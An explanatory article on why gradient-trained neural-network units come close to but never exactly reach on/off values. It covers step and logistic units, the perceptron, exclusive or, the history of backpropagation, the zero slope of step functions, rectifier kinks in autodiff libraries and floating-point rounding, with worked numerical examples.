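# Why neural-network units trained by gradient descent are nearly, but not exactly, on or off

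## Units, thresholds and learning by gradient descent

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made by combining many copies of a simple element called a unit (or a neuron, after the brain cells that inspired it). A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results, and uses the sum to compute a single output, which usually becomes an input to other units. Engineers usually start with arbitrary weights and use a training procedure to adjust them a little at a time until the network gives acceptable answers on a set of examples.

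In the earliest models, a unit output either 1 or 0. Networks trained by gradient descent, the standard modern procedure, use units with a continuous range of outputs. After training, though, some of these units are so close to one of two values on most inputs that "on" and "off" describe them almost perfectly. The small differences from those two values matter for training, because gradient descent works by following slight changes in a unit's output. They also matter for interpretation, because treating such a unit as a yes-or-no answer discards any information in its exact value.

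### One unit with real numbers

Take a unit with two inputs, x1 = 1 and x2 = 2. Each input has a weight, the number by which the unit multiplies it, and the unit adds one further number, the bias, to the total. With weights w1 = 0.6 and w2 = −0.2 and a bias b = 0.1, the total is

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b = 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3.

This total, z, is the pre-activation. The unit passes it through an activation function, whose output is the unit's activation. The step function gives 1 when z is above a threshold and 0 when it is below; with the threshold at 0, this unit outputs 1. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is a smooth S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and at z = 0.3 it gives 0.574. A threshold can be rewritten as a bias. A unit that switches on when its weighted inputs exceed 1.5 behaves exactly like one with a bias of −1.5 and a threshold of 0.

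Training needs examples, each pairing an input with a target, the output the network should give. It also needs a loss, a single number for how far the actual outputs are from the targets. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used half the squared difference in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, the 1986 chapter that helped make modern neural-network training widely known. If the target for the logistic unit above is 1, the loss is ½(1 − 0.574)², or about 0.0905.

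Raising w1 from 0.60 to 0.61 moves z to 0.31 and the activation to 0.577, and the loss drops to about 0.0895. This drop is roughly a tenth of the increase in the weight. The derivative of the loss with respect to w1 is the exact rate of change for an infinitely small increase, here −0.104. The derivative is −0.208 for w2, because the input on that connection is twice as large, and −0.104 for the bias. The gradient is the list of all these derivatives.

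Gradient descent changes each weight and bias in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount equal to its derivative times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, the weights become 0.704 and 0.008 and the bias becomes 0.204. The same input now gives z = 0.924, an activation of 0.716 and a loss of 0.040, less than half the previous loss. Rumelhart and colleagues noted that true gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, and a practical learning rate is a compromise between accuracy and speed.

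Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight in a single sweep from the output backwards, which takes about as much computation as running the network forwards once. Nudging weights one at a time would be impractical in a large network, because each nudge requires a fresh run.

### A neuron's firing as a proposition

The step unit is decades older than backpropagation. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) began from what physiologists called the all-or-none law, under which a nerve cell either fires an impulse or does not, and the excitation reaching it determines only whether and when it fires. If so, they argued, a neuron's firing can stand for the proposition that a stimulus sufficient to fire it has occurred. The proposition is true only when the neuron fires, and the wiring between neurons corresponds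 to the "and", "or" and "not" of formal logic.

The McCulloch-Pitts neuron fires when at least a fixed number of its excitatory connections are active together, unless any inhibitory connection is active. A neuron that fires when either of two inputs is active computes "or", and one that needs both computes "and". A neuron with one excitatory input and one inhibitory input computes "this and not that".

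McCulloch and Pitts used an illusion of the skin to show how to design such nets to produce a chosen behavior. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels warm, while longer contact feels only cold. Their net reproduces this with a few hand-placed connections. The neuron for felt heat fires if the heat receptor fired one time step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. The neuron for felt cold fires only if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps.

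These nets do not change with experience, since the last of the paper's five physical assumptions is that the structure of the net stays fixed. McCulloch and Pitts dealt with learning by replacing any net that changes with an imaginary net that behaves the same way but has constant connections and thresholds. They said explicitly that this formal equivalence did not explain the facts. They thought that some of the changes in real neurons came from continuous shifts in threshold, tied to electrical and chemical conditions. But they treated the all-or-none impulse as established physiology, and later researchers kept that part of the model.

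### The perceptron, and the target that hidden units lack

Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, gave step units a way to learn in the late 1950s. His perceptron has adjustable weights, which stay the same when the output is right. If the unit outputs 0 and the target is 1, the learning rule adds a fixed fraction of each input to that input's weight. If the unit outputs 1 and the target is 0, the rule subtracts that amount instead. The bias counts as a weight on a constant input of 1.

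The unit from the earlier example, with a step function and a threshold of 0, outputs 1. Suppose the target is 0 and the fraction is 0.1. The weights drop to 0.5 and −0.4 and the bias to 0, so z becomes 0.5 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.3, and the unit now outputs 0. The rule uses only the inputs and the difference between target and output. It needs no derivative, so it does not matter that the output jumps. The rule is guaranteed to reach a solution to any problem that a network with a single trained layer can solve.

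A single step unit cannot solve many problems. With two inputs, it divides the plane of possible inputs along a straight line and outputs 1 on one side of it. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, report that one unit can compute 14 of the 16 logical functions of two binary inputs, and that this share becomes very small as the number of inputs grows. The two exceptions are "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is 1, and its opposite.

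Adding one unit solves the problem. Rumelhart and colleagues gave a network for exclusive or with a hidden unit, which sits between the network's inputs and its outputs. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5. It receives the two inputs directly, each with weight 1, and the hidden unit's output with weight −2. When one input is on, the output unit receives 1 and switches on. When both are on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off.

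The perceptron rule cannot find the hidden unit's weights, because it needs a target for each unit it adjusts and the examples give targets only for the output unit. The hidden unit's target cannot be worked out from the examples either, because a different hidden unit would work as well. For instance, the network also computes exclusive or if the hidden unit switches on when at least one input is 1, its connection to the output unit has weight 2, and the direct connections from the inputs to the output unit have weight −1.

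| Inputs | Required output | Hidden unit that detects "both" | Hidden unit that detects "at least one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the two middle rows, the hidden unit must be off in one solution and on in the other. Which value is wrong depends on weights elsewhere in the network, which also change during training.

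Early researchers therefore had to choose between the two kinds of network described in LibreTexts' *New Powers of Old Networks*: multilayer networks that people wired by hand, in the manner of McCulloch and Pitts, and weaker networks that learned but had no hidden units. This division is a little too simple, since Rosenblatt's best-known machine had an intermediate layer, although he connected it at random and trained only the layer after it. He also tried to construct error signals for intermediate units using rules of thumb, but had no general method. At Stanford, the engineer Bernard Widrow and his students failed to find learning rules for several adaptive layers and, as Widrow and Lehr recount, turned to signal processing.

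Backpropagation can train hidden units without a target for each one. It calculates each hidden unit's error signal from the errors of the units that receive its output and the weights of the connections to them. This requires every unit the error signal passes through to have a usable derivative, which a step function lacks.

### Did the 0-or-1 neuron delay backpropagation?

Backpropagation came more than a decade after the perceptron rule, even if all that was missing was a smooth curve in place of the step. Widrow and Lehr date the perceptron rule's publication to 1960 and the first version of backpropagation for neural networks to 1971, when Paul Werbos developed it as a doctoral student at Harvard. He published it in his 1974 dissertation, but it remained almost unknown until others rediscovered the method in the 1980s.

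One suggested cause is that researchers believed real neurons were 0-or-1 devices and considered continuous units biologically unrealistic. The evidence includes a story Werbos has told several times about taking his idea to Marvin Minsky, the MIT computer scientist whose 1969 book with Seymour Papert, *Perceptrons*, had set out the limits of single-layer networks. On a podcast half a century later, Mind Matters News' *Dr. Paul Werbos* (2021), he said that he had offered Minsky joint authorship of the solution, and that Minsky declined because people who modelled the brain would turn against him. In the next episode, Mind Matters News' *Paul Werbos* (2021), he described showing Minsky textbook recordings of neurons and asking whether they looked like square waves. He said Minsky answered that the neuroscientists all believed in ones and zeros and that an outsider's data would not change their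 minds.

Werbos gave an earlier version of this argument in Anderson and Rosenfeld's *Talking Nets*, a book of interviews with pioneers of the field. He granted that single nerve impulses are all-or-none, but argued that modellers should represent the volley, a burst of impulses whose strength varies continuously. This version of the argument is better, and it shows that the two men need not have disagreed about physiology. A modeller has to decide whether a unit's output stands for a single impulse or for the rate of impulses, which is not all-or-none.

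This account comes from the recollections of one participant with a stake in the matter. The tellings consistently say that Minsky feared for his standing with the biologists, but the dialogue is not a record of what anyone said. Minsky later gave a different explanation. In an interview published in 1991, he remembered Werbos's idea and called it trivial. He said he had not thought it practical because it needed a great many repetitions and such procedures usually got stuck at a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves, although better settings exist.

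Geoffrey Hinton's recollections offer some support for the biological explanation. He has said that in the 1980s his students refused to program backpropagation, partly because they thought neurons could send each other only bits. But he has also said that his own first objections included local minima. Belief in the 0-or-1 neuron probably did discourage some people from trying smooth units. It cannot explain the whole delay, least of all the years after 1974, when the method was in print but hardly anybody read it.

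### Exactly binary and nearly binary units

An exactly binary unit, such as a step unit with any weights, can output only two values. A nearly binary unit has a continuous range, but its outputs lie close to one of two values on most inputs. A useful definition must state how close and on how many inputs, for example within 0.05 of 0 or 1 on 95 per cent of a given set. A logistic unit outputs 0.9975 at z = 6 and 0.0025 at z = −6, so it meets this criterion if at least 95 per cent of its pre-activations are at least that far from zero. At z = 0.3 it outputs 0.574, which is neither on nor off. The same unit, with the same weights, can therefore be nearly binary on one set of inputs and not on another.

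Gradient descent with exact derivatives cannot train the weights that lead into a hidden step unit, because a tiny change in those weights almost never changes the unit's output, so the derivative is zero. Werbos's *Backpropagation Through Time* describes backpropagation as a way to calculate derivatives exactly in any large system built from known, differentiable functions, a description that excludes step functions.

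Unlike a hidden step unit, a step unit at the output has a known target, so the perceptron rule can train it. Gradient descent can train it too if the loss ignores the step. Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff took this approach in their Adaline, a single adaptive threshold unit. Their algorithm compares the target with the weighted sum rather than the step's output, and the weighted sum changes smoothly with the weights.

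The claim also applies only to exact gradients. Hidden binary units can be trained by other means, and researchers were doing so by the 1980s. Hinton and his colleagues trained Boltzmann machines, whose units switch on and off at random with probabilities that depend on their inputs. In 1987 Widrow, Winter and Baxter devised Madaline Rule II to train several layers of hard-step units.

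## Why the error signal stops at a step function

Backpropagation computes how a hidden unit's weights affect the loss by multiplying the slopes between them. A step function has a slope of zero on both sides of its threshold, so it makes the whole product zero. The derivation shows which weights stop learning as a result, and why some activation functions with sharp corners do not have this problem.

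### The backpropagation recursion

Write z_j for the pre-activation of unit j, f for its activation function and a_j = f(z_j) for its activation. The error signal of the unit, δ_j, is the rate at which the loss L falls as z_j rises:

δ_j = −∂L/∂z_j.

If δ_j is positive, a higher pre-activation would reduce the loss. Gradient descent updates each of the unit's incoming weights by adding the product of the learning rate, δ_j and the activation arriving through that connection.

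An output unit has a target t, and its loss is ½(t − a)². The loss falls at the rate t − a as the activation rises, and the activation rises at the rate f′(z), the slope of the activation function, as the pre-activation rises. Multiplying the two gives

δ = f′(z) × (t − a).

The logistic function has slope a(1 − a). The unit from the earlier example, with an activation of 0.574 and a target of 1, therefore has δ = 0.245 × 0.426 = 0.104. Multiplying δ by the unit's inputs, 1 and 2, gives 0.104 and 0.208, the earlier derivatives with the sign reversed.

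A hidden unit has no target, so its error signal has to come from the units that receive its output. A small rise in z_j raises a_j by f′(z_j) times as much. Unit k, which receives a_j through the weight w_kj, then gets a change in its own pre-activation of w_kj times the change in a_j. The loss falls by δ_k for each unit of that change. Adding up the effects through all the receiving units gives the recursion that Rumelhart and colleagues derived in their 1986 chapter:

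δ_j = f′(z_j) × Σ_k w_kj δ_k.

The calculation starts at the output units and works back one layer at a time, and each layer needs only the error signals from the layers above it.

If f′(z_j) is zero, δ_j is zero, however large the sum beside it. The bias of unit j and all the weights that lead into it stay as they are. Units further down receive nothing through unit j either, because its contribution to their error signals is a weight multiplied by zero. They can still learn through other units that have a non-zero slope, but if every hidden unit is a step unit there are no such routes. (A slope that is merely small shrinks the signal without stopping it, which is a separate problem.)

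A step unit's zero slope does not block learning in the weights leading out of it. The weight from step unit j to unit k changes in proportion to δ_k × a_j, which does not include the slope of unit j. Gradient descent can therefore train the output weights of a network with a smooth output unit and a layer of hidden step units, but the hidden units keep their initial weights. Rosenblatt's best-known perceptron also had trainable output weights and fixed weights in the earlier layer.

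### A misplaced threshold in the exclusive-or network

In the exclusive-or network from the previous section, the input weights are all 1, the hidden-to-output weight is −2, and the output threshold is 0.5. Suppose the hidden threshold is 2.5 instead of the correct 1.5, and both inputs are 1, so the target is 0.

With step units, the hidden unit receives 2, which is below its threshold of 2.5, so it stays off. The output unit receives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 and switches on, which is wrong, and the loss is 0.5. Lowering the hidden threshold to 2.4 moves it in the right direction, but the hidden unit still receives 2 and stays off, so the output and the loss don't change. The loss stays at 0.5 until the threshold drops below 2, when it falls straight to 0.

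If logistic functions replace both step functions and the weights and thresholds stay the same, the hidden unit has a pre-activation of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and an activation of 0.378. The output unit has a pre-activation of 2 − 2 × 0.378 − 0.5 = 0.745 and an activation of 0.678. Lowering the hidden threshold to 2.4 raises the hidden activation to 0.401 and lowers the output to 0.668. This improvement is small, but it is enough to determine which way gradient descent should move the threshold.

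| Hidden threshold | Output with step units | Loss with step units | Output with logistic units | Loss with logistic units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.724 | 0.262 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.678 | 0.230 |
| 2.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.668 | 0.223 |
| 2.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.634 | 0.201 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.186 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.563 | 0.159 |

The recursion predicts the figures for the logistic units. The output unit's error signal is 0.218 × (0 − 0.678) = −0.148, so its pre-activation should fall. The hidden unit has a slope of 0.235, so its error signal is 0.235 × (−2) × (−0.148) = 0.070. Lowering the threshold by 0.1 raises the hidden pre-activation by 0.1, so the loss should fall by about 0.0070. It does fall by 0.0070, from 0.2299 to 0.2228 (both losses are rounded).

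Making only the output unit logistic still leaves the hidden unit with an error signal of zero. If the hidden unit is a step unit with a threshold of 2.5, the output is 0.818 and the output unit's error signal is −0.122. The weighted sum that reaches the hidden unit is (−2) × (−0.122) = 0.244, which has the right sign and a reasonable size. The recursion then multiplies this sum by the slope of the step function, which is zero, so the hidden unit's error signal is zero. Raising the learning rate makes no difference because it multiplies that error signal.

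The step network's loss, summed over all four input pairs, is 0.5 for any hidden threshold above 2, zero for any threshold between 1 and 2, and 1.0 for any threshold below 1. Because the loss is constant within each range and jumps at the boundaries, its derivative is zero within every range. The derivative therefore gives no indication of which thresholds make the network perfect and which give the highest loss.

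Getting stuck on a step function differs from getting stuck in a local minimum. The error surface is flat between steps, so the gradient is zero and no learning rate can move a weight. Rumelhart and colleagues trained logistic networks on exclusive or hundreds of times, and only two runs failed. Both used two hidden units with no direct connections from input to output, and both ended in the same local minimum, where the output was 0.5 for two of the four input pairs. Rumelhart and colleagues noted that a learning rate of 0.5 or above got the network out of even that minimum.

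### Two versions of the requirement

The 1986 chapter by Rumelhart and colleagues requires an activation function to be differentiable and never decreasing. It excludes linear threshold units (step units) because "their derivative is infinite at the threshold and zero elsewhere". It later gives a second reason, that the step function is discontinuous. The chapter also rules out purely linear hidden units. Their derivative poses no problem, but a network gains nothing from hidden units that only add and scale.

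In their *Nature* article *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) instead say that any input-output function with a bounded derivative will do. Read literally, this condition is too weak. A function that always outputs 0.5 has a bounded derivative, since its derivative is zero everywhere, but a hidden unit that used it could never learn anything.

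The chapter's conditions are also too strict in requiring differentiability at every point. This would exclude the rectifier (ReLU), max(0, z), which outputs zero for negative pre-activations and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, so it has no derivative there. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, observed that most researchers had thought smoothness was necessary for gradient training to work well, and that the success of deep networks with rectifiers called this into question.

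The step function stops the error signal because its slope is zero on both sides of the step. The rectifier has a slope of one for positive inputs, so it passes the signal there. The common statement that activation functions "must be differentiable" doesn't explain this difference, because both functions are differentiable everywhere except at one point. A pre-activation hardly ever lands exactly on that point, so it has little effect on training.

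### Continuity, differentiability and a useful slope

A function is continuous if it has no jumps, and differentiable at a point if it has a definite slope there. Neither property guarantees that the slope is useful for training. In his lecture slides *Optimization for ML*, Royer lists both the rectifier and the step function as nonsmooth, and warns that nonsmooth does not mean discontinuous.

The rectifier has a slope of 1 for all positive pre-activations, so it passes the error signal down without shrinking it. In the exclusive-or network, a hidden rectifier with a threshold of 1.5 outputs 0.5 when both inputs are 1. Lowering the threshold to 1.4 raises its output to 0.6 and brings the output unit closer to switching off. At a threshold of 1, the hidden unit outputs exactly 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 for the other three input pairs, which is enough for the network to compute exclusive-or.

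The rectifier fails this test if its threshold starts at 2.5, where the step unit also got stuck. No pair of inputs adds up to more than 2, so the rectifier's pre-activation is negative and its slope is zero on all four pairs. A rectifier trains well only if enough inputs fall on its sloping side. An input that leaves it off doesn't change its weights, but other inputs can turn it on and change them. A step unit's slope is zero on both sides of its threshold, so no input can change its weights.

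A non-zero slope is not sufficient either, because the function may also have jumps that its slope doesn't reflect. Suppose the hidden unit used a tilted step, step(z) − 0.1z, whose slope is −0.1 everywhere except at the jump. With the threshold at 2.5 and both inputs at 1, the hidden unit's output would be too low, and because the slope is negative, lowering the pre-activation would raise it slightly. Gradient descent would therefore raise the threshold for a very small gain and move away from the jump that would have fixed the error, even though the derivative is correct at every stage.

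A function can be continuous and still lack a useful slope. The Cantor function, for example, rises from 0 to 1 without a jump. It equals ½ on the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, ¼ and ¾ on the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on forever. These flat parts have a total length of 1, so the function rises only on a leftover set of length zero. A unit that used this function would have a slope of zero at almost every input, as a step unit does.

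| Activation function | Jumps? | Slope, where it exists | Effect on gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | None | Positive everywhere, tiny far from zero | Trains, slowly where the slope is tiny |
| Rectifier | None | 1 for positive z, 0 for negative z | Trains if enough inputs give positive z |
| Step | One | 0 | No signal |
| Tilted step | One | −0.1 | A signal that ignores the jump |
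| Cantor function | None | 0 | No signal at practically every input |

A workable activation function must therefore have a non-zero slope over enough of the inputs it receives, and no jumps that make the slope a poor guide to the effect of a larger change in input. It can still have a few isolated kinks.

### What automatic differentiation returns at a kink

Most programmers write the network as a program and leave the recursion to libraries such as TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX, which apply the chain rule to each operation in the program. This technique is called automatic differentiation. The library has to return some number even where no derivative exists.

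PyTorch's documentation page *Autograd mechanics* lists rules for choosing a gradient, which PyTorch applies in order. If the derivative exists, PyTorch uses it. If the function is convex around the point (roughly, if it bends only upwards), PyTorch uses the subgradient closest to zero. A subgradient is the slope of a straight line that touches the graph at the point and never rises above the graph. At the rectifier's kink, every slope from 0 to 1 qualifies, so PyTorch uses 0. TensorFlow and JAX also use 0, according to *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021).

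PyTorch also returns a derivative of 0 at a jump. Rounding to the nearest whole number is a staircase of step functions, and in *Torch.round() gradient*, a thread on PyTorch's discussion forum, a user asked how the library handles it in the backward pass. Someone replied with a short piece of code that differentiates the rounding function at 1.5 and gets 0. Rounding jumps at 1.5, so the "infinite" derivative in the 1986 chapter did not appear even there. Another reply explained that rounding is differentiable almost everywhere but useless for learning. It contrasted rounding with clamping, which cuts values off at a minimum and a maximum and has a slope of 1 between them. Clamping can be useful for learning so long as enough of the input stays inside that range.

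Automatic differentiation gives the true derivative at almost all inputs for nearly every function used in deep learning, including those with kinks. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) proves this for functions made of pieces that are each analytic, meaning infinitely differentiable and equal to their own Taylor series, with boundaries that analytic functions also define. The paper also shows a flaw in the usual defense of kinks, which is that they occupy no length on the number line, so training will never hit them. If one function always outputs ½ and the next is a rectifier shifted so that its kink is at ½, then every input lands on the kink.

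A step function also meets that definition, since it is constant at 0 on one side of a boundary and at 1 on the other. The zero derivative that a library returns for a step unit is therefore correct, but it contains no information about the jump.

In *What Does Automatic Differentiation Compute for Neural Networks?*, Park, Chun and Lee (2024) counted how often training hits a kink in practice. They trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, using three activation functions with two kinks each. Judging by the size of the networks and the number of training steps, each run computed roughly 380 million hidden pre-activations. On average, these hit a kink 0, 9.8 and 13.8 times per run, depending on the function. At every step, the library still returned a generalized derivative, meaning a weighted average of gradients found arbitrarily close by. This result does not carry over to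 step units, because Park and colleagues assumed continuous activation functions throughout.

A pre-activation of exactly zero is rare, but it can still affect training. Bertoin and colleagues trained two copies of a rectifier network from the same starting weights on the same examples, with the slope at the kink set to 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. In exact arithmetic, the two runs would almost certainly stay identical. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, they were identical until the 65th update, when one pre-activation came out as exactly zero, and they drifted apart from then on. In 64-bit arithmetic, the difference disappeared. Bertoin and colleagues also tested 1,000 random settings of the weights for a network with three hidden layers. The choice of slope changed the output of backpropagation on the digit images at least once for all of the settings in 16-bit arithmetic, 40 per cent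 in 32-bit and none in 64-bit.

The choice could also affect the trained network. Test accuracy fell as the value moved away from 0, and in some cases training failed altogether, although common techniques such as batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, reduced the effect considerably. The value at a single point can therefore matter, but the kink is not a serious obstacle, because the default value of 0 was also the most stable. For a step unit, changing the value at the threshold would not help, since the slope would still be zero for nearly every input.

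### Why averaging over examples does not restore the slope

One objection is that networks learn from many examples at once, so a small change in a threshold will usually change the answer on a few of them. The average loss might then fall smoothly even though the loss on each example jumps.

Suppose a step unit has one input x, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The target is 1 when x is above 0.3 and 0 otherwise, but the unit's threshold is 0.6. The unit is wrong whenever x lies between 0.3 and 0.6, which is 30 per cent of the time, and each mistake has a loss of 0.5, so the average loss is 0.15. Lowering the threshold to 0.59 reduces the average loss to 0.145. The loss keeps falling at a constant rate of 0.5 until the threshold reaches 0.3, so a method that could follow this slope would find the correct threshold.

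Backpropagation computes a derivative for each example and combines the results, rather than computing the slope of the average loss directly. Rumelhart and colleagues stated in the *Nature* article that the derivative of the total error is the sum of the derivatives for the individual cases, and modern training averages them over small batches. For x = 0.45, the loss is 0.5 whether the threshold is 0.6 or 0.59, so the derivative is zero. It is also zero for every other x except 0.6 itself. These derivatives therefore average to zero, although the slope of the average loss is 0.5.

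The two numbers differ because the whole improvement comes from examples that cross the threshold. Moving the threshold from 0.60 to 0.59 corrects the answer for the 1 per cent of examples that lie in between. Each correction removes a loss of 0.5, which accounts for the full drop of 0.005. The loss on each of these examples falls in a jump, which a derivative does not capture. Logistic units have no jumps, so every example contributes a little to the change, and the average of the derivatives equals the derivative of the average.

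A real training set is finite, so even the average loss is not smooth. With 100 evenly spaced examples, it falls in steps 0.01 wide and 0.005 high. With a million examples, each step would be a millionth of the range wide, and the graph would look like a ramp but still be flat at almost every point. Comparing the loss at two well-separated thresholds would reveal the downward trend, but doing so for each weight in turn would require the separate loss evaluations that backpropagation avoids.

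Making a step unit switch on at random smooths the expected loss, but on any single run the unit still outputs either 0 or 1, and the derivative through that output is zero. Suppose the hidden unit in the exclusive-or network switches on with a probability given by the logistic function of its pre-activation, while the output unit remains a step unit. With the threshold at 2.5 and both inputs at 1, the hidden unit is on with a probability of 0.378. The loss is 0 when it is on and 0.5 when it is off, so the expected loss is 0.311. Lowering the threshold to 2.4 reduces this to 0.299. Bengio and colleagues showed that the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the pre-activation is the slope of the logistic function times the difference between the loss with the unit on and the loss with it off, which here is 0.235 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.118. A single run gives only one of those two losses,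 so a training method needs either an estimate of the other or a substitute for the slope.

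## How smooth activation functions come close to on and off

A logistic unit has a nonzero slope everywhere, so it doesn't block the error signal as a step unit's zero slope does. It can still behave almost exactly like a step unit if few of its pre-activations lie near the threshold. The fraction near the threshold depends on the steepness of the curve and the spread of the pre-activations.

### The logistic function and its slope

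The logistic function s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) has slope s(1 − s). This slope is largest at z = 0, where the output is 0.5, and shrinks as the output approaches 0 or 1.

| z | Output s(z) | Distance from 1 | Slope s(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.2500 |
| 2 | 0.8808 | 0.1192 | 0.1050 |
| 4 | 0.9820 | 0.0180 | 0.0177 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Negative values of z mirror these, because s(−z) = 1 − s(z). At z = −4 the output is 0.018, and the slope is the same as at z = 4.

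The distance from 1 is 1/(1 + e^z), which is almost e^(−z) when z is large. Each increase of 1 in z then divides the distance by about 2.72, but no finite z makes it zero. The slope equals this distance multiplied by s, which is nearly 1 when z is large, so the last two columns almost agree. As a logistic unit approaches on or off, its slope shrinks at nearly the same rate as its distance from that limit.

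Many older networks use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. It is the logistic curve s on a different scale, since tanh(z) = 2s(2z) − 1. Its steepest slope is 1 instead of 0.25, and its off value is −1.

### Gain and the band in between

Multiplying the pre-activation z by a gain g changes the activation function from s(z) to s(gz). Multiplying all the unit's weights and its bias by g has the same effect, so a unit whose weights grow during training gets a higher gain even if no gain is set explicitly.

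At z = 0.3, the pre-activation in the first example, the output is 0.574 with a gain of 1, 0.953 with a gain of 10, and within 10^(−13) of 1 with a gain of 100. As the gain g rises, gz grows without limit in magnitude for any fixed z other than 0, so the output tends to 1 if z is positive and to 0 if z is negative. At z = 0 the output is 0.5 for every gain. The logistic function therefore converges to the step function at every point except the threshold.

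The sigmoid σ(gz) approaches a step function as the gain g rises, but more slowly for inputs near the threshold. At any gain, the input z = 0.4/g gives an output of about 0.6. Raising the gain therefore moves the inputs that give intermediate outputs closer to the threshold but does not eliminate them.

The width of the band of pre-activations z that give outputs between 0.01 and 0.99 is one measure of how gradual the switch still is. At gain g, the output is 0.99 when gz = ln 99 ≈ 4.595 and 0.01 when gz ≈ −4.595. The band is therefore about 9.19/g wide, which is 0.919 at a gain of 10 and 0.0919 at a gain of 100.

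The share of inputs in this band depends on how the pre-activations are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, practically all inputs fall in the band at a gain of 1, about 35 per cent at a gain of 10, and about 3.7 per cent at a gain of 100. Beyond that, each tenfold increase in gain cuts the share by a factor of ten, but the band never vanishes at a finite gain. The unit needs a gain of about 47 to meet the example tolerance used earlier, which requires outputs within 0.05 of 0 or 1 on 95 per cent of inputs.

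A normal distribution centered on the threshold is an unfavorable case, because inputs are most concentrated near the threshold. If half the pre-activations instead cluster around 1 and half around −1, each cluster with a standard deviation of 0.25, only 1.5 per cent of inputs fall in the band at a gain of 10. A unit can therefore be nearly binary because its curve is steep or because few of its inputs fall near the threshold.

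The slope of s(gz) is g × s(1 − s), so its peak rises with the gain. At a gain of 100, the slope is 25 at the threshold but less than 10^(−11) at z = 0.3. The output rises by a total of 1 at every gain, and 98 per cent of that rise takes place inside the band. A higher gain narrows the band, so the same rise takes place over a smaller range of z.

### Targets that a logistic unit can reach

Rumelhart and colleagues pointed out in their 1986 chapter that a logistic unit cannot output exactly 0 or 1 without "infinitely large weights", so it can only approach binary targets. If the target is 1, the loss ½(1 − a)² keeps falling as the input z rises but never reaches zero, so no finite value of z minimizes it. Raising the output a from 0.9 to 0.99 requires raising z from 2.20 to 4.60, and each further nine after the decimal point requires another 2.3.

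Rumelhart and colleagues therefore typically used 0.1 and 0.9 as targets, although they wrote as if they were aiming for 0 and 1. A unit reaches a target of 0.9 exactly at z = ln 9 ≈ 2.20, where the loss is zero and the slope is still 0.09. However, a perfectly trained output unit then stays 0.1 away from fully on or off, so it would not count as nearly binary within a tolerance of 0.05. Hidden units have no targets, so this choice does not directly limit how close they come to 0 or 1.

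### When rounding produces an exact 0 or 1

The 1986 remark is true of real numbers, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) stress in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that theorems about networks usually assume infinite precision, which no implementation has. Under the usual standard for computer arithmetic, computers by default round to the nearest number they can store and break ties by choosing the one whose last binary digit is 0.

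A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, so the closest available number below 1 is 1 − 2^(−24). Rounding turns anything within half that gap of 1 into exactly 1. The logistic function is 1/(1 + e^z) away from 1, so the result is exactly 1 when

1/(1 + e^z) ≤ 2^(−25), that is, when z ≥ ln(2^25 − 1) = 17.33.

The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in deep learning, has eight significant bits. The closest number below 1 is 1 − 2^(−8), so the condition becomes 1/(1 + e^z) ≤ 2^(−9), or z ≥ ln 511 = 6.24. The older 16-bit format float16 has 11 significant bits but a much smaller range.

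| Format | Logistic is exactly 1 from | Logistic is exactly 0 from | Tanh is exactly ±1 from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | z = 17.33 | z = −103.97 | z = ±9.01 |
| float16 | z = 8.32 | z = −17.33 | z = ±4.51 |
| bfloat16 | z = 6.24 | z = −92.88 | z = ±3.47 |

The logistic function reaches exactly 0 at inputs much further from zero than those where it reaches exactly 1, because these formats can represent numbers far closer to 0 than to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the unit with normally distributed pre-activations and a gain of 100 outputs exactly 1 on about 43 per cent of inputs but exactly 0 on only about 15 per cent. Tanh has no such asymmetry, since its two extremes are 1 and −1.

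All these figures apply when the computer finds the exact value of the function and rounds it once. A program that follows the formula step by step, rounding each time, reaches 1 at a slightly smaller z, because 1 + e^(−z) already rounds to 1 at z = 16.64 in 32-bit arithmetic and at about 5.5 in bfloat16. Real implementations can also be slightly inaccurate. The proofs in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) allow the logistic function to be off by up to ten units in the last binary place. An upward error of that size could produce an exact 1 from about z = 14.3 in 32-bit arithmetic. Some programs replace the function with a faster substitute, which may round to 1 at a different point from those in the table. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) reports that using a polynomial approximation of the logistic function in one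 part of a language model made the whole model about 8 per cent faster.

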